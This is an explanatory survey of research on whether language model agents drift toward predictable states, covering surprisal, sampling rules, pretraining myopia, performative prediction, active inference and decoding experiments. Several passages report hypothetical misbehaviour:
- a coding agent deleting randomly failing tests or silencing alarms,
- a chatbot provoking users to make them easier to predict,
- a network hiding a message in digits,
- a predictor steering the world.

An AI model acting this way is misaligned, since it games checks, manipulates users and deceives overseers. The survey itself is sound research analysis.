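# Do language model agents drift toward states they find easy to predict?

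## Surprise, entropy and three versions of the claim

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train it to predict human-written text, then usually train it further to answer questions or carry out tasks. The resulting model can be repetitive. When continuing a story, it may start repeating one sentence endlessly. As a chatbot, it may give nearly the same answer whenever someone asks for an idea. As an agent, which can run commands and read the results, it may issue the same failing command over and over.

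Language models are first trained to predict text, which may suggest a single cause: a pull toward situations the model can easily predict. Such a pull would matter most in agents, because an agent's actions partly determine what it reads next. An agent with this pull might avoid unfamiliar files and untried experiments, which would be a more serious fault than dull prose. This suspicion combines three separate claims, and stating them precisely requires defining some terms.

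### Tokens, surprisal and entropy

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure with its own rules then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses the distinction between producing this probability distribution and choosing a token from it. Both steps cause some of the repetition in generated text.

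The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it beforehand:

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the text before position $t$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0, a token at even odds has 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. Talk of a "surprised" model means no more than this, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) takes care to note.

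Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects from the next token before seeing it:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

Entropy is close to zero after "The capital of France is" and high after "The story begins with" (both are Aboulalaâ's examples). Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average surprisal over a text. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely tokens.

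Temperature, $T$, is a sampling setting that replaces each probability $p(v)$ with one proportional to $p(v)^{1/T}$. At $T=1$ the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Lowering $T$ below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens, and raising it above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

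A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower its average surprisal on a huge, fixed body of text. Post-training is everything after that: imitation of chosen answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's output and makes high-scoring output more likely. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that the model never receives its own output as input during the first stage. When the model is in use, its output is continually fed back to it. Researchers call text on-policy when the model reading it also wrote it.

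An agent is a language model run in a loop. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) divides the software around the model into layers. A harness sets up the computer environment and checks the final result, a scaffold runs the loop, and tools such as a command line let the model act. On each turn, the scaffold passes the model the task and the history so far. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the history. An agent's input therefore mixes its own tokens with error messages, file contents and web pages that it did not write. In a closed loop, the input consists mainly of what this model or other models wrote earlier.

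### A coin that lands heads nine times in ten

A system built on probabilities need not tend toward its most probable outcome. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely single run is all heads. Each head has a surprisal of $-\ln 0.9$, so this run averages 0.105 nats a flip, and no other run is as easy to predict. Yet its probability is only $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

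Any particular run with ten tails is rarer still, by a factor of $9^{10}$, roughly 3.5 billion. But there are about 17 trillion ways to place ten tails among 100 flips, and together those runs have a probability of 13 percent. Widen the net to between five and fifteen tails and the figure is 94 percent. These are the typical runs. A run with exactly ten tails averages

$$0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.325 \text{ nats a flip},$$

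which is the coin's entropy. The same thing happens with a much milder bias: *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) uses a coin with heads at 0.6, and there too 100 heads is the likeliest single outcome and lies well outside the typical set.

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends the argument to language models, where the probabilities change from token to token. It calls a string "over-typical" if its average surprisal is below the model's entropy along that string by more than a fixed margin. As strings get longer, the fraction of all grammatical strings that are over-typical shrinks exponentially.

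A faithful sampler, one that draws from the model's own probabilities at temperature 1, produces about ten tails in every 100 flips of the coin and averages 0.325 nats of surprisal per flip, so it does not lean toward the most likely sequence, which is all heads. A greedy sampler produces 100 heads every time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of heads rises to 81 in 82, and the average surprisal, measured by the original coin's probabilities, drops to 0.13 nats. The coin is the same in all three cases, so the sampling rule alone can cause a lean toward predictable outcomes.

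Developers have a practical reason to accept some of that lean. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3 percent of the probability at each step. A sampler that follows the model's probabilities exactly is then practically certain to draw at least one such token in 500, and all the later text builds on that mistake. Chat systems therefore usually exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses continuations of "The cat" to show that entropy falls below its usual band when text turns repetitive and rises above it when text turns to gibberish.

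The coin's flips are independent, whereas a language model's probabilities depend on the preceding text. If each head made the next head a little more likely, even a faithful sampler could settle into an almost unbroken run of heads. Measurements are needed to determine whether language models behave like this second coin, and under what conditions.

### Three claims

**Output narrowing** is the claim that a model's outputs are less varied than the text or the options it could draw on. For example, an agent shows output narrowing if it invents fifty customers for a test database and gives most of them the same few surnames. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model gives nearly the same answer every time to a prompt that allows many. The test is to give the model the same open prompt many times and count the different answers. G. and Lindsey, for example, sampled fifty replies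 to requests such as "Think of a food" and recorded how many different topics came up. Replies support the claim if they vary less than a sensible reference, such as people's answers or the base model's, and count against it if they vary as much. The reference matters because some prompts have only one right answer, so a model that always gives 4 as the sum of 2 and 2 has not narrowed anything.

**Feedback drift** is the claim that a model's own output, returned as input, makes its later output steadily more predictable. For example, an agent might write a daily status report with its earlier reports in its context. The first few reports differ, then the phrasing settles, and by the third week each report is a copy of the last with a new date. Unlike output narrowing, which could exist from the first token, drift has to develop over time. If the claim is right, entropy should fall step by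 step while the model reads its own text, and the fall should weaken or disappear when an experimenter substitutes comparable text from another source. Entropy that stays level or rises counts against the claim.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, took such a measurement by giving models the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program and letting them continue. At each position they compared the model's entropy on its own continuation with its average surprisal on the human original. Average surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly, so a mild decline is not evidence of drift. Entropy rose on text that base models sampled at temperature 1. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported the same rise in GPT-2 and in an older type of network. G. and Lindsey, working with twenty continuations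 per temperature from the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, found that entropy was roughly flat at temperature 1 and fell at lower settings. The broadest version of the claim, that any model reading its own output becomes more predictable, is therefore false. A conditional version survives, in which the sampling rule and post-training determine whether the text becomes more or less predictable.

Drift toward predictable states also differs from having an attractor, which is a state or cycle that a repeated process returns to from many starting points. In a chain experiment in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached the word ATTITUDE within one or two steps from any starting word. A one-word attractor is bound to be easy to predict. But if two chatbots kept returning to one theme in ever-changing words, their conversation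 would have an attractor without low surprisal.

**Predictability seeking** is the claim that a model picks outputs or actions because they make its later inputs easier to predict. Suppose an agent has changed some code and can check the change either by running a test whose outcome it cannot predict or by rereading its own summary of what it did. The agent is seeking predictability if it rereads the summary because it can predict what the summary says, even though the test is quick to run and more useful.

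An action can be likely without having predictable results. An agent facing a crash may give a probability of 0.95 to the command that opens the log, yet have very little idea what the log contains. The action has low surprisal, but the observation that follows has high entropy. The relevant quantity is the entropy of the observation given the action, $H(o \mid h, a)$, where $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action and $o$ is the observation it returns. Predictability seeking is the claim that lowering this entropy makes the model more likely to choose $a$, when the alternatives are equal in effort, in value for the task and in the familiarity of the action itself. The best support would be an agent that prefers the option with the more predictable result, and switches options when an experimenter swaps the two results and lets it learn of the swap. No preference, or a preference for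 the more informative option, would be evidence against the claim.

### Why the claims are hard to tell apart

Three mechanisms could explain why an agent runs the same failing test twenty times. The model may give high probability to only one command in this kind of situation, which is output narrowing. Each repetition in the history may make the next one more likely, which is feedback drift. Or the agent may rerun the test because it can predict exactly what the failure message will look like. A transcript of the twenty attempts fits all three explanations. An experimenter can distinguish them by deleting the earlier attempts from the history, or making the test return something different each time, and seeing whether the loop breaks.

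Only predictability seeking would make an agent avoid parts of its environment *because* they are informative and surprising. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) produced this behaviour in small reinforcement-learning agents, which were not language models. Their test world had an empty "dark" room and a room with two moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could freeze a particle by tagging it. An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations often stayed in the dark room and left the particles alone. An agent rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them. Their proposed method rewarded stable beliefs about the whole world, including the parts out of view, and that agent went looking for the particles and froze them.

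Hiding is thus only one way to seek predictability. *SMiRL* (2019) gave agents more reward for states resembling those they had already met, and in unstable surroundings the agents had to keep acting to hold conditions steady. A coding agent with a similar drive might look busy, deleting a test that fails at random or silencing a noisy alarm. An agent can therefore seek predictability without repeating itself, and repetition alone doesn't establish that it is doing so.

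Researchers have long disputed whether a surprise-minimising agent must end up in the dark room. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says that an agent that minimised only expected surprise under its own predictions would go to the most predictable place it could find. This no longer follows if the agent also has a goal or values information. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that surprise always depends on what an agent's model predicts, and that most creatures would find confinement in a dark room very surprising. Language model agents have tasks, so a weak pull toward predictability might show only when two options serve the task almost equally well.

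Some predictability is useful and has little to do with avoiding the unknown. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, argue that an agent pursuing a long-term aim needs to be able to largely predict its own future actions, much as a writer needs an outline. Such an agent can still seek information it can't predict. For example, it can decide in advance to open the log, find the last error and search for it, without knowing what the log will contain.

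### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show what a training objective rewards and what an ideal learner would do under it, but not that real training finds that solution. Levine notes that agents trained to maximise a reward often do not seek it in use. Decoding experiments keep the weights fixed and vary the sampling rule, so they can show whether repetition comes from the model's probabilities or from the sampling rule. They are relevant to narrowing and to drift within a single text.

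Training experiments compare a model before and after a stage of training, or train successive models on text from earlier ones, which can cause a loss of variety and accuracy known as model collapse. These experiments can identify what caused a change, but a narrowing of the model's output doesn't show that it has a preference about its future inputs. Closed-loop runs are the most direct test of drift, but they remove most of the outside text that might break a loop, so applying their results to ordinary agents requires care. Records of agents at work come from real settings, but a stall may be due to a confusing tool, a lost piece of history or a lack of ability rather than drift.

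Only choice experiments, which offer an agent options that differ in how predictable their results are, can isolate predictability seeking, but they are easy to misread. Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions in agents' working environments. In over 90 percent of attempts on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, agents saw a notice that a certain command would return the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 percent. This could reflect either aversion to the unexpected or habit. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents also lack the mechanism for curiosity, because they don't predict how much an action would improve their understanding of the environment and act on that prediction. An agent without curiosity will leave much unexplored without being averse to it. To show avoidance, an experimenter would need to add a condition in which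 agents already know roughly what the planted command returns, with its usefulness unchanged, and find that they use it more.

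## What training rewards: arguments from theory

Pretraining only trains a model to lower its surprisal on text that already exists. The model gains nothing in pretraining by making later text easier to predict, so any incentive for an agent to do this would have to come from somewhere else.

### A text fixed in advance

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to minimise the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \ln p_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}_{<t}\big),$$

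where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th document in the training corpus. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the same formula as the standard objective for language models. At every position, the model reads what the writer actually wrote up to that point. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.01 to the writer's next word. The training program records a loss of 4.6 nats and moves on, with the writer's word in place and the model's own favourite discarded. No prediction ever changes what the model has to predict next.

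Average surprisal also splits into two parts, which shows what training can and can't lower. Write $r$ for the distribution of human writing and $s$ for the model's distribution, as Levine does. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}[-\ln s(x)] = H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,s).$$

The first term is the entropy of human writing, which the model can't affect. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal from using $s$ to predict text that follows $r$. It is zero only when the two match, so training can lower the loss only by bringing $s$ closer to $r$.

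For example, suppose that after a certain passage, half of all documents continue with token A and half with token B. The text after A is formulaic, and the model's total loss on it is 0.1 nats. The text after B is varied, and the total loss is 3 nats. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on the token and an average of 1.55 on the text that follows, or 2.24 altogether.

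If the model shifts toward A and gives it a probability of 0.9, half the documents still continue with B, so the loss on the rest is still 1.55 nats. The average loss on the token is now 1.20 nats, because the loss is 2.30 nats whenever B appears. The total loss rises to 2.75 nats.

The result reverses if the model is scored on text it generates itself. It then writes A nine times in ten, so it usually has the easy continuation to predict. Its expected surprisal is 0.325 nats for the token plus 0.39 for the rest, a total of 0.72.

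| Probability given to A | Loss on the fixed text (nats) | Expected surprisal on its own text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.55 | 2.25 | 2.09 |
| 0.9 | 2.75 | 0.72 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.10 |

Raising the probability of writing A from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss on self-generated text by 1.53 nats. Of that, 0.37 nats comes from less uncertainty about the token, which is output narrowing. The other 1.16 nats comes from reaching the easy continuation more often, which is steering. A model scored this way would do best by always writing A.

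In the second row, a small lean toward A raises the loss on the fixed text by only 0.005 nats, while on self-generated text it would lower the loss by 0.15 nats. Pretraining therefore penalizes the lean only slightly when two tokens are nearly tied, so even a weak incentive in a later stage of training could produce one.

Steering would also show up in longer stretches of text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots. It proves that minimising next-token loss produces models whose output can't be distinguished from the training data by tests with limited computing power. A model that wrote A nine times in ten would fail a simple test, such as counting the As. Real training stops short of the minimum, so real models have errors, but the objective doesn't push those errors toward easy text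 in particular.

### Thinking ahead without steering

Writers on AI alignment forums have argued about this using the term "myopia", meaning a predictor's disregard for the future. The term has caused confusion because a model can take the future into account in several ways. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum essay from July 2023, distinguishes these ways.

Pretraining directly rewards a model for predicting further ahead when this helps it predict the next token, as it often does. For example, working out the possible replies helps a model predict a strong chess player's next move.

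Training also rewards computation done early for use later. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a mechanism called attention lets the network look up results it computed at earlier positions. If a computation at position 10 helps predict the token at position 50, the optimiser strengthens that computation, even if it doesn't help predict the token at position 11. In the essay's example, the network retrieves the Eiffel Tower's location as soon as it reads "The Eiffel Tower", although the next word is almost certainly "is". A network of limited size may therefore predict one token slightly less accurately in order to predict later ones better.

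In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) measured how much this early work, which they call pre-caching, matters. They trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories and, in one version, blocked the training signal that runs from later prediction errors back to earlier computations. Blocking it raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, although the blocked models still represented parts of speech and other simple grammar about as well. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports similar results from informal experiments at the AI safety company Conjecture with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, where the block reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones.

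Early computations change how well the model predicts later text but don't change the text, so they are not steering. Pretraining still rewards a predictor that ignores how its outputs will change what it later has to predict, which the essay calls consequence-blindness. Little of this early computation even seems to be done specifically to prepare for later tokens. Rofin and colleagues looked in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for the internal features most useful for guessing tokens several places ahead. The features with the strongest effect on later predictions contributed less to those guesses than features that mainly affected the next-token prediction. They conclude that look-ahead arises mostly because the same information helps at neighbouring positions.

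A reader's comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* illustrates the question with a toy network. One part reads an input $x$, a second predicts $z_1$, and a third predicts $z_2$ after being given the true $z_1$. Suppose $z_1 = 0$ always leads to $z_2 = 0$, while $z_1 = 1$ leads to something complicated. Training still does not push the second part to predict 0 more often, because the third part never receives that prediction.

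In the comment's other case, one part hides a message for another in its answer. Let $z_1$ be the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and $z_2$ the eleventh, and suppose only the second part is large enough to calculate them. The second part could help the third by answering 55.0000000000034, with the ninth number, 34, hidden in the decimals. Training would remove those digits, because they make the answer for $z_1$ wrong and the third part never receives them.

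Some plans for AI safety depend on the myopia of pretraining. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes getting useful work from a powerful predictor by asking it to predict what, for example, a team of human researchers would write. The plan needs a model that makes each output its best prediction, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. In the paper's deliberately extreme case, a model that did choose outputs this way might turn the world into a supercomputer for making good predictions. The paper assumes myopia, but it lists "an agent maximizing long-run predictive accuracy" among the things a language model might turn out to be. It treats prediction as the easiest objective to instil because prediction is so simple.

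So both camps can accept the A/B calculation and still disagree about what a trained model will do in situations where training gave it no guidance. Those who expect trouble argue that training teaches a model general habits, such as using any available pattern that bears on the upcoming data. A capable enough model might also learn facts about itself, including how its outputs affect what it reads next. By combining the two, it might make self-fulfilling predictions, even though no training step ever rewarded one. The other camp replies that any such prediction is a worse guess at the next token of a fixed text, so training would gradually remove the tendency to make them.

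That reply is strong only for cases that occur in training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a case outside training, in which a model may have trained only on historical data and then run in a setting where it knows it can influence the outcome. The training data doesn't determine whether the model will steer the outcome or keep predicting as before, since both behaviours fit the data equally well.

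*Joint Scoring Rules* also mentions search, which can make a program favor easily predicted futures even when the consequence-blind model inside it does not. In the A/B example, the two tokens are equally likely, but a typical passage that begins with A has a probability of about $0.5 \times e^{-0.1} = 0.45$, and one that begins with B about $0.5 \times e^{-3} = 0.025$. A search for the single most probable passage will pick A almost every time, because B's probability is spread over many continuations and the search ignores all but the best of them. An ordinary sampler, which draws one token at a time from the model's own probabilities, picks B half the time.

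### Training on whole outputs

Reinforcement learning drops the fixed text. The model writes a complete answer or works through a complete task, a grader gives the attempt $y$ a reward $R(y)$, and the optimiser follows

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)\big].$$

This kind of training makes every token in a high-scoring attempt more likely, including tokens that mattered only because of their effect on later steps. An agent can therefore learn to act for the sake of later consequences, such as opening a file early on because the contents will help it twenty steps later.

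The reward $R$ determines which consequences count. If the reward were minus the surprisal of the model's own text, training would move down the right-hand column of the table until the model wrote only A. Rewards for a model's own confidence come close to this. Most rewards measure something else, such as whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. If A and B lead to correct answers equally often, a reward for correctness favours neither, however predictable the text after A is.

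Training can still favor predictable states indirectly. If the model makes fewer mistakes in familiar states, the tokens that lead there will receive more reward, and training will strengthen them. An agent with a limited number of steps may therefore learn to prefer a familiar tool to an unfamiliar one. In principle, this preference disappears wherever the unfamiliar tool works better, but whether it does in practice depends on how precisely the model has learned to distinguish those cases.

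Reinforcement learning can also train a model on fixed text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model writes out some reasoning before guessing the next token of an existing document, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Training rewards reasoning that improves the guess, but the reasoning can't change the correct token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses a similar method, with a longer segment as the target. A model has an incentive to steer toward predictable text only if it both influences the text it must predict and is rewarded for the lower surprisal.

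### Predictions that change their targets

Both conditions can hold outside language modelling. A traffic forecast can cause a jam by sending drivers to the road it recommends. A video site shows people what it predicts they will watch, which makes them more likely to watch it. Researchers call such cases performative prediction, a name that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces to the "performative utterance" in the philosophy of language.

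*Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the framework, defines two kinds of success. Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that results from using a predictor $\theta$. The predictor is *performatively stable* if no other predictor does better on $D(\theta)$, so that its optimality "cannot be refuted" by the data it induces, in the words of *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). It is *performatively optimal* if no other predictor would have lower error on the data resulting from its own use than $\theta$ has on $D(\theta)$. A predictor can be stable without making people more predictable, whereas a search for the optimum rewards making them more predictable.

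Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, describe how a video platform might profit by rewarding creators for consistency, so that their audiences become easier to forecast. Training a predictor on past viewing data gives the platform no reason to do this, because its predictions can't change data it has already collected. It does have a reason if it runs randomised experiments, which let it compare versions of the predictor by the behaviour each one produces. The paper also shows that the less a platform can influence its users, the less it can gain by steering them instead of only predicting them.

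When a forecast can influence the outcome, an incentive to steer is also an incentive to misreport. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability $p$ that a concert will sell out, and the publicity makes the true chance $0.2 + 0.6p$. If the paper prints 0.5, the chance is 0.5 and the expected surprisal is 0.693 nats. If it prints 0.8, the chance rises only to 0.68, so the forecast is wrong, but the expected surprisal falls to 0.667 nats because the outcome is less uncertain.

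Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report that maximises the expected score is generally not honest. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings this report as close to honest as desired. This is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a language model predicting the next token has many thousands of possible outcomes.

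Whether any of this applies to language models depends on what developers do with text that models have influenced. The usual thing is retraining: collect new data, some of it written by earlier models, and minimise the loss on it as if it were fixed. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out where that leads. Let $P^*$ be the next-token distribution in fresh human text, $P_t$ the model after round $t$, and $\lambda$ the share of training data that the latest model wrote. With unlimited data and a perfect fit,

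$$P_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)P^* + \lambda P_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_t - P^* = \lambda^t (P_0 - P^*).$$

If a model starts out giving A a probability of 0.9 when the human figure is 0.5, and it writes 90 percent of each new training set, its probability for A falls to 0.64 after ten rounds and 0.55 after twenty. The human-written tenth of the data gradually moves the probability back toward 0.5, and the fact that A leads to easier text doesn't affect the calculation. If the model writes all of the data, the probability stays at 0.9 rather than climbing toward 1.

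Keeping all the old data slows the recovery a great deal. If each round adds as much text as the original pool held, and a tenth of the added text is human, then by Hardt's formula about half of the original error remains after a thousand rounds. The result also describes an ideal case. Real chains of models can degenerate where the ideal one would not change, because finite samples lose rare words and a low sampling temperature would make a model's output less varied than the distribution it learned. This loss of variety is accidental, though, since nothing in the training loop rewards a model for making future text easier to predict.

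This helps with a scenario from a forum essay that Yitz wrote mostly in a chatbot's words. In it, a chatbot that keeps training on its own conversations after release learns that emotionally stirred-up people are easier to predict, and begins to stir them up. Continual training alone is not enough to produce this, because each update takes the user's reply as given and makes the model better at predicting it, but does not reward the provocative remark that prompted the reply. The scenario also needs something like an optimiser that rewards low surprisal over whole conversations, or a company that tries out many versions and keeps the one with the lowest prediction error on the users it talked to. Either is easy to build, which is a reason to check how a system was trained before deciding what it has an incentive to do.

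### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, gives a broader reason to expect agents to seek predictability. According to the theory, living things constantly reduce the gap between the sensory input they predict and the input they get, either by revising their predictions (perception) or by changing the world to match those predictions (action).

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models already fit most of this description. They have a generative model of their input, and training reduces its errors. They also act, in the sense that people publish their text and carry out their plans. But they lack a tight loop from action back to perception, because the effects of a model's output reach its successor's training data only a year or so later, if at all. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten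 this loop by training on published model output, on user conversations and eventually on a continuous stream of live data. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their own predictions.

A companion essay, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, proposes a mechanism. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula, and many people learn the explanation from it and repeat it in papers and blogs. The explanation then appears throughout the data for the next training run, which reinforces whatever computation produced it. The essay calls its predictions speculative and says this process doesn't require the model to want anything.

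The mechanism is plausible, but its result differs from the dark room. The world's text moves toward the model's, which shrinks the divergence term in the earlier split of average surprisal but can leave the entropy term as high as it was. A world full of the explanations the model gives most often would resemble the model's output without being monotonous. Explanations also spread because people find them useful, and usefulness has no fixed connection with how predictable an explanation makes the text that follows it.

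Today's agents read the result of each command before choosing the next, which partly closes the loop between their actions and their observations. *Predictive Minds* counts features such as web access as only a minimal version of this loop, because what happens in use doesn't change the model's weights. An active inference agent also compares possible actions by the observations it expects from them, whereas a language model's sampler draws the next token by its probability. Reading the results of its actions therefore gives a language model agent the information it would need to seek predictable results, but not a rule for choosing actions that way.

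The theory also has to answer the dark-room objection. The standard reply is to change what surprise is measured against. In Levine's account, the agent scores a plan partly by how surprising the expected observations would be under a *goal* distribution, which describes the observations the agent is meant to have. If a person's goal distribution favours a core temperature near 37°C, being cold counts as surprising even when the person expected it, so they put on a coat.

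An example with made-up numbers shows how much this changes. In the dark room a creature is certain to see darkness, so the entropy of what it will see is zero. In a kitchen it is equally likely to see any of eight things, which gives an entropy of 2.08 nats. The dark room therefore has the lower expected surprisal under the creature's own predictions. Now suppose its goal distribution gives darkness a probability of 0.001 and each of the eight kitchen sights 0.1. Under that distribution, expected surprisal is 6.9 nats in the dark room and 2.3 in the kitchen.

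The reply saves the theory, but the theory then no longer predicts that agents will drift toward predictable states. If an active inference agent's goals determine what counts as surprising, it may seek variety or monotony, depending on those goals. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* notes that the literature describes humans as having "fixed priors", beliefs that work like wants and make the system prefer some states. We can therefore infer little about whether a language model will avoid the unfamiliar from the claim that it is an active inference agent. We would also need to know its fixed priors, and measuring those takes experiments on its behaviour.

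### An agent rewarded for unsurprising states

*SMiRL* shows what happens when designers do reward predictability. Its agents are small reinforcement-learning systems that play video games or control simulated bodies. As an agent goes along, it fits a simple statistical model $p_{\theta_t}$ to all the states it has met in the current episode. Its reward for reaching a new state is

$$r_t = \ln p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1}),$$

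which is minus the surprisal of that state. At the end of the episode the record is wiped. The agent learns over many such lifetimes, and because it seeks the highest total reward, it can accept some surprise now in return for less later.

The Tetris experiment used a board four squares wide and ten high. The statistical model tracks how often each square has been full. If a square has been empty nine times in ten, the agent's penalty is 0.105 nats for finding it empty and 2.3 nats for finding it full. A board that keeps filling up therefore brings large penalties, and the agent learned to clear rows. After training, it played almost perfectly and never lost, doing about as well as an agent rewarded for the game itself. Two agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied heaps of blocks, and their scores got worse.

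The other environments gave similar results. In a shooting game called TakeCover, the agent learned to dodge fireballs almost as well as one trained on the task reward. A simulated humanoid at a cliff edge braced itself against the ground, because falls lead to many irregular positions. On a treadmill running backwards, it hopped forward to stay on. In HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and the doors that lead to a safe room move between episodes. The agent learned to search for the doors. This search could be mistaken for curiosity and made the start of the episode more surprising, but it led to a quiet end.

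What the agents treated as normal depended on their recorded history, which the researchers could alter. When an episode of Tetris started with a checkerboard pattern in the record, the agent tried to build a checkerboard. A language model agent with a real drive toward predictability might treat its context in a similar way, preserving whatever state the early part of the transcript had made familiar, whether or not that state was tidy.

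These skills depend on an environment that keeps changing. *SMiRL* notes that doing nothing would otherwise be enough to keep surprise low. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same kind of reward in two small simulated environments. In one, butterflies moved about at random, and the surprise-minimising agent learned to catch them, since fewer butterflies mean fewer possible scenes. In the other, a maze where nothing else moved, the agent stood in place and ignored the goal. An agent rewarded for *high* surprise found its way through the maze but did not catch the butterflies.

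The agents in these experiments had a strong incentive to avoid surprise, because they received a reward for low surprise at every step and had no other goal. Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks provides a comparable incentive.

### Competent agents look the same

In Tetris, the agent that minimised surprise and the agent that played for the game's reward ended up playing about equally well. Both kept the board low and the game going. It would be hard to tell them apart by measuring only how predictable their boards were, even though only one was rewarded for predictability.

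The same confusion arises with any agent that is good at its job, because surprisal usually falls over the course of a successful task. The agent repeats what works, so its actions become regular. It prevents accidents, so fewer unexpected things happen to it. It also learns from exploring, so an agent reading through an unfamiliar code base will find the later files easier to predict than the early ones.

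Active inference makes the problem worse because it can redescribe almost anything an agent does. The theory's founding observation, as reported in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), is that organisms seem to act in ways that "can be interpreted as" gathering evidence for their own model of the world. Because that description fits every competent agent, it can't identify which agents seek predictability for its own sake.

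A hypothetical choice between two commands shows how an agent that cares only about predictability would differ from a competent agent that knows the odds. Suppose a familiar command succeeds 95 percent of the time and an unfamiliar one 60 percent. Both agents will use the familiar command, because it is more likely to succeed and its result is more predictable, with an entropy of 0.20 nats against 0.67. Now suppose the familiar command fails 95 percent of the time, which leaves its result just as predictable. The competent agent will switch to the unfamiliar command, while the other agent will keep using the familiar one. Feedback drift could produce the same persistence.

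## Repetition loops in generated text: decoding experiments

A language model's own recent output can be enough to get it stuck in a repetition loop, with no task, tool or reward involved. Plain text is therefore the simplest place to look for feedback drift.

### Likely text and human text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and had it continue each one for up to 200 tokens under different decoding rules. Two of the rules, greedy decoding and beam search, aim for the most probable text. Beam search does this by extending several likely partial texts in parallel, 16 in this experiment. The researchers measured the perplexity of each continuation under GPT-2 itself, and counted a continuation as looping if it ended in a phrase repeated at least three times.

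| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Text generated by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding) is much more predictable than human text, averaging 0.41 nats of surprisal per token against 2.52. Text sampled from the same network at temperature 1 looped about as rarely as human text, so at this length the loops came from greedy decoding.

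At temperature 1, however, occasional implausible tokens made the text incoherent, and its perplexity was nearly double that of human writing. To fix this, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which many developers still recommend. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95 percent, and samples only from those.

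### Each repeat makes the next more likely

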